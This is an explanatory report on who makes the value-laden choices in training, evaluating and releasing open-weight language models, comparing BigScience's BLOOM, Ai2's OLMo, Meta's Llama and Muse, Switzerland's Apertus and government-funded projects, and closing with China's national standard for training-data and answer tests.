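# Who decides what goes into an open-weight model's training and evaluation

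## What an open-weight model is and where choices are made

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, so a person who has them can reuse and modify the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, explains. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights and outsiders can only send requests to its service. Most well-known open-weight models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, translate or write code.

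Having a model's weights is not enough to understand how it came to behave as it does. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download but whose training information OpenAI has withheld. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose makers also release the training data, code and recipe, so that outsiders can see what went in and, with enough computing power, train the model again. The term "open source" doesn't reliably distinguish the two. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 projects, notes that developers use the term inconsistently and that the Open Source Initiative's definition accepts sufficiently detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself. The Swiss project Apertus sets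 a stricter standard in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which says a fully open project should publish its weights, data, code, recipes and values, meaning the written principles that shape the model's behaviour.

People receive an open-weight model after somebody has decided which languages it learns and which requests it refuses. A small team can make all of these decisions alone and still publish everything.

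### The four main cases

- BLOOM (2022) came out of the BigScience Workshop, which the company Hugging Face coordinated and which drew more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations, with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. The workshop released the model and, according to Linåker and colleagues, an open text dataset called ROOTS.
- OLMo is the work of Ai2, which GeekWire describes as a Seattle-based nonprofit; its Olmo 3 generation (2025) has 7 and 32 billion parameters and comes with full training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, as a team member wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. On 30 November 2026 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* added five small fully open models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters.
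- Llama is a family of models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which began publishing them in early 2023 and stopped after Llama 4 in 2025, as VentureBeat recounts. Meta's newer line is called Muse, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents its latest open-weight member, with 816 billion parameters.
- Apertus is a government-led model, meaning one that a public body commissions or pays for as a public project: two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released the first fully open versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which also handles images and sound, on 24 July 2026, and the project plans version 2.0 for 2027.

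### The stages of a model's development

Developers train a model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. They test it along the way and then decide whether and how to release it. Each step involves choices that depend on values as well as technical evidence.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most resources. The model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model with a general command of language but little training in how to behave as an assistant. Someone has to decide how much of the corpus is English. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the share was 93 percent for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with French next at 1.8 percent. For Apertus, around 40 percent of the training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up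 to the hype*. Experiments can measure how much English performance a model loses when other languages take up more of the corpus, but someone still has to judge how large a loss is worth accepting so that Romansh speakers get a usable model.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI training, says outsiders probably can't give meaningful input on pretraining data because there is so much of it, and that participation is likely to be more useful in later stages. This argument is persuasive for decisions about individual documents, but less so for a general rule, such as a minimum share for each national language, which a committee could set without reading any of the data.

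Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it sample answers, then give it preference data, which consists of pairs or rankings of answers that show which one to favour. Safety tuning, a part of post-training, sets what the model refuses and how it handles harmful or contested requests. If a user asks whether abortion is wrong, for example, the model could lay out the main positions, defend one or decline to answer. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes similar options for any principle on which a public remains divided. A model can present the range of reasonable views, follow one version of the principle by default while keeping others available for particular settings, or abstain and defer to a human. A test score can't determine which option is right, and declining is not neutral, because it leaves the user without an answer.

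Some developers write such choices into a model constitution, a list of principles they use in training to score the model's answers. The Apertus team publishes one, the Swiss AI Charter. When developers rely only on preference data, the values stay implicit in thousands of individual rankings. Beltoft and colleagues point out that nobody can then read, cite or argue with those values.

Evaluation begins with a decision about what to score. Ai2 compared Olmicro with 37 other base models on its own suite of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The suite covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. The largest Olmicro model averaged 56.5, and the rival SmolLM3 averaged 56.7. With a gap that small, adding one more subject could reverse the order. The Apertus team also tests translation and cultural knowledge, and Xu and colleagues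 report that their smaller model leads fully open models of its class on cultural benchmarks. A team that didn't run those tests couldn't report such a lead and would have less reason to work towards one.

At release, the developer decides which models to publish and on what terms. Meta has changed its approach more than once. Its first Muse model, released in April 2026, was proprietary, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a break with Llama. By August, Meta was promising open weights again, according to Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). In October, it released Muse Spark Open but withheld a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, for security and performance reasons, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.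 Security tests can inform such a decision, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for wider access.

Terms of use also differ between open-weight models. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use, though many developers pay nothing. Apertus has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads it must first accept an acceptable-use policy.

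### Three degrees of outside involvement

Developers often describe their projects as participatory or community-led, terms that cover very different arrangements. The standard way to tell them apart comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) studied American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, where officials had to involve residents and often did so for show. Arnstein, who had advised the government on one of those programmes, defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked eight forms of it by how much control citizens had over the result.

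On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein grouped the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Residents receive information, give opinions or even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents begin to gain power only at partnership, where they negotiate with officials and share decisions. The top two rungs are delegated power, where residents have the dominant say in decisions, and citizen control, where they run the programme.

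For AI models, three degrees are enough to start with: data donation, consultation and binding say.

Data donation means giving text, speech, labels or feedback without a vote on how developers use them. Arnstein's ladder has no rung for it, because no one was asking the residents she wrote about for data. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) add a category for it, which they call participation as work, in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. Their example is ImageNet, a dataset of millions of pictures used in much of image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, and crowd workers labelled them. In this sense, they all take part in every product built on the dataset. Much of this kind of work is done without consent, credit or pay.

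Consultation means asking people for their views without being bound by the answer. For example, Ai2 says in a project update that its researchers are approaching scientific communities to make sure its next models are useful to them. Consultation can change a decision, as it did in Denver, where planners wanted to teach poor residents to be better consumers because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But nothing obliged the planners to listen, which was Arnstein's objection to consultation on its own.

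Binding say is the power to make, change or block a decision, and it covers the top three rungs. A vote alone does not give people that power. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. The residents had not helped draw up the plan that included the clinic.

Some activities, such as ranking a model's answers for pay, are hard to classify. The raters express preferences, and Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, count this as consultation. On the definitions above, however, the raters are donating data, because the development team has already set the standard they apply and they have no vote on what happens to their rankings. It would be consultation if the team asked them what the standard should be.

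Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought that real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also wrote as an advocate and considered higher rungs better. Beltoft and colleagues use the ladder more neutrally. They argue that asking for input with no duty to act on it can be legitimate, as long as the organisers state which rung they are on and why. A harder problem is that the users of a general-purpose model, unlike the residents of a neighbourhood, can be almost anywhere. Suresh and colleagues argue that this limits how much affected communities can shape such a model.

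### Four questions to ask of any decision

A group can have one kind of binding authority over decisions and lack another, so it helps to consider each kind separately. Four questions cover most of the differences: who proposes a decision, who approves it, who can block it, and whether the reasons for it are public.

Arnstein's account of Philadelphia shows why having a binding say should be separated from having the final say, which is the authority to settle a decision when participants disagree. The city wrote a funding application of more than 400 pages, then asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to protest, won time to review it and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation, the Area Wide Council, gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, money to hire its own planners and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled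 its objections. Federal law still gave the elected city council the last veto, so residents had a binding say but not the final say.

The table sets that arrangement beside the release of Muse Spark Open, going by what Meta has announced.

| Question | Philadelphia's neighbourhood plan | Release of Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | City agencies and the residents' organisation | Meta |
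| Who approves? | A joint committee, then the city council | Meta, using thresholds from its own framework |
| Who can block? | The residents' organisation, until talks settle its objections; the city council | Meta; the announcement mentions no outside body |
| Are the reasons public? | Residents' representatives may attend all planning meetings | In part: Meta published test results and promised a fuller report |

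Publishing the reasons for decisions gives nobody a vote, but the other powers are less useful without it. In Arnstein's time, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Anyone can read in a model constitution what a model should do, but publishing a rule is different from publishing the reason for it. Beltoft and colleagues want each statement to include its source and justification, so that readers who disagree have something to contest.

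### Why open weights do not give outsiders a say

The developer of an open-weight model chooses the corpus, tunes the behaviour, picks the tests and writes the licence before publishing the weights. Most open language models follow what Linåker and colleagues call a "develop-then-release" approach, with minimal collaboration before release. BigScience is one of the few exceptions they name.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, offers a stricter test, taken from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a well-run commons, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A firm's owners set its rules, and downloading its model gives the user no say in them.

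Releasing a model's weights gives other people useful power over their own copies. For example, Swissinfo reports that AI Singapore adapted Apertus and other models to several Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION project. But the adaptation didn't change the original, and everyone who downloads Apertus itself still gets the Swiss team's choices. Those who adapt it also get many of these choices, because a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular use, inherits the limitations and biases of the model it is built on, as Suresh and colleagues note.

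Training a new model from scratch on different text would avoid this, and full openness makes that possible, at least for small models. Ai2 pretrained its smallest Olmicro model in about a day on a single eight-processor machine, and its largest in about a week on sixteen such machines. A university group could repeat that with a corpus it chose. Training the first Apertus models took 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a national supercomputer, so few critics of that corpus could afford to train a replacement.

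In the workshop discussions behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), several participants said that openness does not automatically produce inclusive development or governance, while others saw it as the main route by which collective governance could emerge. One argument for the second view is that users of a model may hope to influence its next version. Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS that version 1.5 incorporates feedback from the first release. This was consultation, since the team chose which feedback to act on, and it came too late to affect the original corpus. Xu and colleagues built version 1.5 by training the first models further, so it still builds on the text that the team selected before September 2025.

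## Who has the final say inside each project

The developer may be a company, a research institute or a large group of volunteers, and its members rarely have equal authority. One manager may settle disagreements among hundreds of contributors, so the number of contributors is a poor guide to who decided.

### Five ways to organise a project

Linåker and colleagues compared these arrangements by interviewing 17 developers from 14 projects. They searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for language models with more than 100 adaptations and kept the 250 with the most downloads over 30 days. They found no community-driven projects this way, so they added some they already knew of. Only six of the 17 interviewees came from projects on the list of 250.

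The study sorts the projects into five organisational forms. Its sample favours successful and well-known projects, so it can show the range of arrangements but not how common each one is. The interviewees were all developers, who may describe their own work too favourably, and the team didn't separately interview users or ordinary contributors.

| Form | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's own or contracted staff |
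| Single research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, under some influence from partners and donors |
| Several organisations, led by a research institute | Germany's OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers with a nonprofit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, Poland's Bielik | A core group that works for the nonprofit or is close to it |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with strong influence and sometimes the final say for the company |

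Nonprofit and company sponsorship can be hard to tell apart. Aya, a multilingual project with more than 3,000 contributors, came from the nonprofit arm of the company Cohere. Linåker and colleagues class it under nonprofit sponsorship in one passage and company sponsorship in another.

Across the projects, few outsiders take part before a model is released. During pretraining, they mostly contribute data, expertise or computing time through arranged partnerships. Post-training involves even less collaboration. Hugging Face, for example, let a few start-ups test unfinished versions of SmolLM and used their feedback before publishing the finished model. After release, anyone can adapt a model, report faults or add test results.

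The developers gave practical reasons for involving few people in the early stages. One at Ai2 said a team has to plan any collaboration before work starts, because a new partner changes the experiments. The same developer said most organisations guard their training methods closely. A developer of Bielik said few people in Poland had the expertise to train a model and that involving 300 people would be inefficient.

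These are good reasons not to let hundreds of people run a training job, but weaker reasons to deny outsiders a say in general rules, such as which languages a model learns or which requests it refuses. The interviews leave this question open. Safety and responsible practice hardly came up in them, which Linåker and colleagues call striking, so the study is less informative about who makes a project's value-laden choices than about who runs it.

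### How BigScience organised its volunteers

BigScience opened up the early stages further than most projects, and several of its participants later wrote about how it worked. It began in late 2020 and early 2021, when Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, talked with managers at GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer, about how its nearly 2,700 processors could be used for AI. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they quickly settled on training a language model with around 100 billion parameters. The project then applied for a large grant of computing time, naming openness, inclusion and responsibility as its driving values.

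The decisions to build one very large model, and to build it on a machine with a fixed timetable, therefore came before most volunteers arrived. But while organisers were still working out the detailed goals, they approached grassroots and advocacy organisations, national libraries and universities in regions that the project was missing. Linåker and colleagues report that the organisers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then opened the project to anyone, which brought in around 1,000 people.

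The project launched in May 2021 with ten working groups. Participants could start more, and the number grew to 30, with groups on subjects such as model design, engineering, evaluation, data and law. A few chairs organised each group's work and joined bi-weekly calls with the chairs of the other groups. Participants could read every group's working documents, and they made many technical decisions in public discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some groups, including those on biomedical and historical text, later became separate projects.

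Decisions were supposed to rest on consensus. Before moving ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022), written by three Hugging Face employees who took part, distinguishes this from unanimity. Discussion continued until the group had dealt with all major objections, but not everyone had to agree with the outcome. A volunteer could hold up a decision by raising a serious objection, though somebody had to judge whether it was serious and whether the group had answered it.

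### An ethical charter adopted by questionnaire

The same rule applied to the project's ethical charter, which was meant to guide later documents such as the model's licence and its rules on data. Volunteers from different disciplines discussed it for months, in bi-weekly meetings and in writing. Jernite and colleagues list the five values the volunteers agreed on: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Three were already in the grant request, so the volunteers confirmed and elaborated much of the original programme and added two more values.

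The drafters wanted people from different cultures to be able to accept the charter without first agreeing on a single moral theory. They drew on the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict, and ranked none of the values above the others. This probably made the charter easier to adopt, but it also limited how much people could settle by consulting it. For example, openness is a reason to publish a model's weights, while responsibility may be a reason to withhold them if people could misuse the model. Because the charter doesn't rank the two, whoever applies it has to choose between them.

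Getting people to take part was difficult, but engagement rose once there was a first draft to react to. The organisers put the final version to participants in a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire left less room for detailed discussion, but it reached people who had no time for ethical debates. Unlike the New Haven residents in Arnstein's account, BigScience's participants could help write the text before the organisers asked them to approve it. The paper doesn't report how many participants answered the questionnaire or how they voted.

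### How many people took part

More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience and gained access to its discussions. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 of them, or about 30 percent. They found a place of residence for 308 of those contributors, who lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The figure of 66 countries often cited for BLOOM refers to a wider group of participants.

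Traceable contributions are an imperfect measure, because someone who fixed a small piece of code would leave a trace in the released files, while someone who raised a decisive objection on a call might not. Still, the figures suggest that the group doing most of the work was much smaller than the headline number.

Only 24 people, 2 percent of those who registered, answered the survey at the end of the project, and they may have been unusually committed. Most had joined as unpaid volunteers. They rated communication within their own working group highly but communication between groups much lower, and some disliked the dominance of English or had struggled to get oriented after joining late. Almost 70 percent said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out. Asked what they would change, most wanted a bit more direction, a chance to join earlier and more funding.

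### Consensus among volunteers, authority at Hugging Face

Akiki and colleagues call BigScience "very bottom-up and consensus based", but they also write that when slow discussions threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning resources to it. Two Hugging Face employees worked as programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt the project would have achieved what it did without this help, but they present it as support for the volunteers.

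Linåker and colleagues describe a more concentrated arrangement, in which Hugging Face kept decision-making power and its chief scientific officer had the final authority. They report that between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time, and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. However, a BigScience participant told them that one working group worked directly with the machine. Both statements can be true if Hugging Face staff in that group handled the contact with the administrators, but some doubt remains about how exclusive the company's role was.

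The essay by Jernite and colleagues helps to reconcile the two accounts. Some decisions, such as the timetable for the whole project, involved several working groups with different priorities. The chairs and any other available members discussed these decisions until they reached consensus or, in a few cases, decided to ask another core organiser to "make a call". Hugging Face's own employees had every reason to stress how collective the project was, so this admission from them deserves some weight. It also supports a middle position, in which volunteers had a binding say in ordinary decisions, because a group had to answer their objections, but a small core had the final say. The senior member of that core was also one of the project's founders.

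None of the three accounts lists the disputes that the core organisers settled. The volunteers kept most of their power if the organisers only fixed dates, but if the organisers also chose between competing designs or sets of languages, they made some of the project's most important decisions. Dates can also matter a great deal, because the supercomputer's schedule set a deadline for the training text, and any source a group was still discussing then would be left out.

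Hugging Face also had informal influence. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it couldn't raise its own funds, pay contributors or hire staff. Volunteers fitted the work around their jobs, while Hugging Face's employees could attend call after call. Discussing a decision until nobody objects favours people who have time to keep objecting. Volunteers who disagreed with Hugging Face could leave, but they couldn't easily take the computing time with them.

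### Meta keeps decisions on Llama inside the company

Meta developed Llama with very little outside collaboration before release. Its own or contracted staff designed the models and had the final say. Users could send requests and comments, but Meta could choose whether to respond. Linåker and colleagues found this to be typical of company-led projects.

A Meta developer told the researchers that Llama and its derivatives had reached 650 million downloads and that people had published about 60,000 adapted versions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company wanted as many people as possible to use Llama because wide use would help improve it. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to pay attention to what users wanted, especially when their requests would increase adoption. It had little commercial reason to respond to a small language community whose members were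 unlikely to affect the download figures.

A few organisations had closer contact with the development team. AI Singapore consulted with the Llama team through private Slack channels and received early access to models, in the hope of improving how the models handle Southeast Asian languages. Data providers in India donated material in Indian languages. The interviews cover Llama, not the newer Muse models, but Meta also kept the decision to release Muse Spark Open to itself.

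### Ai2 depends on its donors

Ai2 also makes its own decisions about OLMo, but it depends on outside funding. Linåker and colleagues say such funding gives partners and donors "soft power" over research institutes. Events at Ai2 in 2026 show how this can happen.

In March, Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive and Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, took over on an interim basis. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that the board had to weigh whether keeping pace with technology companies was the best use of charitable money. Hilf also said work on OLMo would continue. Clark still had the interim title in May, according to Ai2's *Newsletter archive*.

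The institute's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. The fund had been giving Ai2 an overall sum each year. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites people with knowledge of the situation who said that the fund was moving to proposal-based funding and would probably favour practical applications over new open foundation models. The researchers who left included Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the leaders of OLMo, and the article links their departure partly to the change in funding.

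This change affects who decides, because a donor who funds individual proposals can approve or reject each one, while a donor who gives a general yearly sum leaves the institute to choose its projects. Ai2 would still select the training text and tests for any model it built, but the fund would strongly influence whether it could afford to build the next one, and perhaps that model's size and purpose.

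The evidence for this shift comes from unnamed people, and a spokesperson for the fund said its strategies were still being developed. GeekWire reported that the fund's chief executive, Lynda Stuart, who had favoured applied work, then left in May without a public explanation. Ai2 also has support from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia, which are backing a five-year, $152 million programme to build open models for science. That commitment remained in place after the change of leadership.

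More recent events fit either reading. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections. That is the kind of applied project the Allen fund was said to prefer. But at the end of that month, Ai2 announced a week of fully open releases, including the small Olmicro models and tools for training models.

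Outside researchers can influence Ai2 without giving it money. One group studied rare pieces of text that make language models fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced part of the problem to pieces the models had barely seen in training. Such a cause is much easier to check when a developer publishes its training text. Although the researchers had no vote at Ai2, a developer there told Linåker and colleagues that the finding started a line of work that improved the institute's own models. Influence through evidence works better for technical faults than for disagreements about values.

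### Contracts and grant agreements

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme at the National University of Singapore, puts most outside contributions to SEA-LION under contract. Staff have to agree with each partner on what it can supply, partly to protect the university's reputation. One of its developers called the process somewhat bureaucratic, but said many partners gave far more than their agreements required because they wanted to help the region.

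A contract protects partners more than an open call does, because they can negotiate the terms or refuse to sign. The agreements set out what each partner will contribute, but the institute keeps its authority over the model as a whole. Partners who do extra unpaid work presumably don't gain more control over the model.

In OpenGPT-X, Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, led ten organisations from research, business and the media, with funding from the federal economics ministry. The grant agreement gave each organisation a defined role. TU Dresden, a university, handled evaluation, while others worked on computing infrastructure, data filtering or training. The partners set out in joint agreements how they would share authority.

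Fixing the ten partners' roles made the decision-makers easier to identify than in BigScience, where working groups appeared as people proposed them. The team that tested the model also had some independence, because it belonged to a different organisation from the one leading the project. But once the roles were fixed, a group outside the partnership had no obvious way to join, even if the model affected it. Linåker and colleagues trace the project to a proposal that a Fraunhofer researcher and his supervisor started in 2021 to build an open and reproducible equivalent of GPT-3. As in BigScience, a few people had settled the basic aim before the wider group formed.

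### EleutherAI separates core tools from side projects

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as an online collective trying to build an open alternative to GPT-3, uses different rules for different kinds of work. Its core team controls two widely used software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them. A developer there said the team values community suggestions but makes the decisions itself, because thousands of people rely on the testing library and a careless change could break their work.

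Volunteers have more freedom in EleutherAI's Discord channels, where they can organise their own projects. Some have also gained control of official ones. If the staff like an idea but have no time for it, they may ask whoever suggested it to lead the work. This resembles the delegated power near the top of Arnstein's ladder, though only for projects that the core team is willing to hand over. It also tends to favour people with the skill and spare time to run a project, who may not be those most affected by a model.

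Bielik follows a similar pattern. Its founders make the critical decisions about training, while a wider community builds tools and answers surveys.

### Are committees too slow?

The EleutherAI developer criticized BigScience, telling Linåker and colleagues that the project "was done by committee" and that this took a great deal of work and time. The developer also argued that when a decision has to guide dozens of people, a committee ends up looking for a compromise rather than real agreement.

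BigScience's own members support the complaint about speed. Akiki and colleagues concede that significantly fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. A few of the modelling groups, the engineering group and a team to filter an existing collection of web text would have been enough. Some of the difficulty, though, came from the subject and the timetable. Ideally, the project would have set rules for handling data before looking for sources, and found sources before preparing the text. Because the supercomputer was available only for a limited time, groups had to do much of this work simultaneously. BLOOM still came out in July 2022, about 14 months after the launch event, with Hugging Face's staff stepping in when deadlines were tight.

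BigScience replies that its purpose was to make the development of a large model more responsible and inclusive, which a handful of engineers could not have done by themselves. This is partly true by definition, since a project that sets out to include many people has to include them. The argument would be more persuasive if participation had also changed the result.

There is some evidence that volunteers shared control of BigScience with Hugging Face. People from many fields worked on choosing the languages and sources for the training text, where a small team might have taken whatever was easiest to collect. In January 2022, 30 legal scholars spent a week on questions from the working groups, such as when privacy law allows researchers to use web pages, and produced a guide to the law in nine jurisdictions. But in these examples, volunteers mostly added work that nobody else would have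 done. Neither BigScience account describes volunteers overruling Hugging Face, which would be much stronger evidence.

Whether the objection to compromise holds depends on the kind of decision. If two groups disagree about a model's architecture, they can run an experiment, and a compromise may produce something worse than either proposal. On value-laden choices, such as how much of the training text should be in Arabic or which uses a licence should forbid, a compromise that most participants can accept may be better than a quick decision by one person. The EleutherAI developer might agree, since they also told the researchers that no single form of governance suits every purpose.

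BigScience's participants drew lessons from the project. BigCode, a later project on models that write computer code, had more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups. Akiki and colleagues advise future projects to appoint programme managers early and to work out in advance which tasks depend on one another. Projects can make these changes without a sponsor taking over the choices about values. For example, a manager can set a deadline for volunteers to choose the languages but leave the choice to them. The project would also need to state beforehand who will choose the languages if the volunteers miss the deadline, and whether that person must publish the reasons.

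## What governments decide when they fund or regulate a model

A government can sponsor, regulate or buy a model, and each role gives officials control over different choices, even if they take no part in the training. They can supply money and computing time, along with a brief that sets the languages and uses the model must support and the legal standards it must meet. They can write rules for the content of training text and the model's answers. They can also run contests or set purchasing conditions that favour some models.

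### Buying a model or building one

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the options for a government that wants to use language models. Several of them led work on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they know the practical problems but also have a stake in the case for building.

A government's quickest option is to pay a company for each use of its model. The company then makes every decision about training and can change its prices or withdraw the service. A government can instead have a model trained from scratch and control every stage. It can also adapt an existing open-weight model, in which case it chooses the additional text and the safety tuning but starts from somebody else's pretraining.

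A government that builds its own model pays for experiments as well as the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that development as a whole takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing power of that run. A project can also fail, as when New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues do not recommend one option for every country, but they suggest that governments with limited money or expertise concentrate on post-training an existing model.

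One argument Lu and colleagues give for building a national model is that a government that relies on a foreign company's model may lose control over how the model presents history or national identity, while a government that owns the model can keep it consistent with national norms. But this argument treats the government's view of those norms as the nation's. When citizens disagree about their history, building a national model lets whoever holds office, rather than a foreign company, decide how the model presents it. Lu and colleagues recommend consulting civil society, but as a way to build trust, and the government doesn't have to follow the advice it gets.

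### What officials fixed and what researchers chose

In Switzerland, officials mainly supplied the computer. Lu and colleagues report that the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 AI processors, prompted the decision to build Apertus because researchers could now test whether such a machine could train a large model. The researchers made most of the value-laden choices. They decided to publish everything, respect data owners' wishes and cover many languages, and they spent a long time defining their data policies.

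They also decided that, to succeed, Apertus had to stay close to the best open models on standard tests and do especially well in languages that other developers neglect. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner of the initiative behind the model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*.

Part of the brief for Apertus came from the European Union, which didn't fund it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, an earlier front page, described Apertus as built to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Switzerland isn't a member of the EU, but a team that wants Europeans to use its model has good reason to follow EU law.

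In late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, Singapore's officials decided that the country should learn to train language models itself. Lu and colleagues describe this as the main reason for SEA-LION and the security of sensitive data as a secondary one. The model was meant to serve Southeast Asian languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which many global models handle poorly.

The team decided how to do this and changed its approach with each version. It trained the first models from scratch, partly because the licence of Meta's first Llama model ruled out commercial use. For versions 2 and 3, it took open-weight models with more permissive licences and trained them further on regional text that it could use legally. For version 4, it went from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion after users said that large models cost too much to run.

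Adapting Llama to make the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION took about 76,000 processor-hours, according to figures collected by Lu and colleagues. Training Apertus, which is the same size, took about 6 million on similar chips, or roughly 80 times as many. But adapting Llama left Meta's original choices of text in place. A government's budget can therefore determine who chooses most of a model's training text, even if no official expresses a view on it.

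Latam-GPT's researchers built a model for Latin America by further training one of Meta's Llama models, which is cheaper than training one from scratch. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project with institutions from across the region, and the development bank CAF has helped pay for it. Public backers set the goal that the model should handle the region's languages and culture better than American models do. The researchers collected text from their partners for the further training, which gave regional institutions influence over the added material but not over the text Meta had already used.

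OpenEuroLLM has a more detailed brief. It has to cover all the EU's official languages, release its data and code, and test its models for safety in line with the AI Act, according to the project's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. The EU's Digital Europe Programme pays €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget. Its partners include Charles University in Prague, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and companies such as Aleph Alpha.

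The brief specifies which languages to cover, but the partners decide how much weight to give each one. A corpus could meet a requirement to cover Maltese with very little Maltese text or a generous share of it. The partners also choose the models' design and the mixture of training text, so they still make some of the most important decisions about language.

When the Portuguese government funded Amália, it asked for a model built for European Portuguese and so decided which variety the model should treat as standard. Prime Minister Luís Montenegro announced the project in November 2024, with €5.5 million of public money, and Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, reported its launch in July 2026. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model trained on whatever Portuguese text is online will mostly learn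 the Brazilian variety. Portuguese universities and research centres then had to find enough European Portuguese text and decide how much other text to add.

### China's limits on training text and answers

China regulates generative AI services regardless of who funds the underlying model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets pass-or-fail tests for these general duties.

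The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. They cover violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and answers that are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The main thresholds are these:

| What the provider checks | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Each source of training text | No use of a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful |
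| The whole training corpus, by hand | At least 4,000 samples, of which at least 96 percent pass |
| The whole training corpus, by software | At least 10 percent of the corpus, of which at least 98 percent passes |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions, with at least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 300 questions, with at least 95 percent refused |
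| Questions it should answer | At least 300 questions, with no more than 5 percent refused |

Providers draw these questions from banks they build themselves, which contain at least 2,000 questions on the listed risks and at least 500 for each of the two refusal tests. The state therefore chooses the subjects and the pass marks, while companies write most of the questions.

The last test in the table keeps a cautious developer from passing by training a model to refuse anything about politics. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and its answers have to be acceptable under the other rules.

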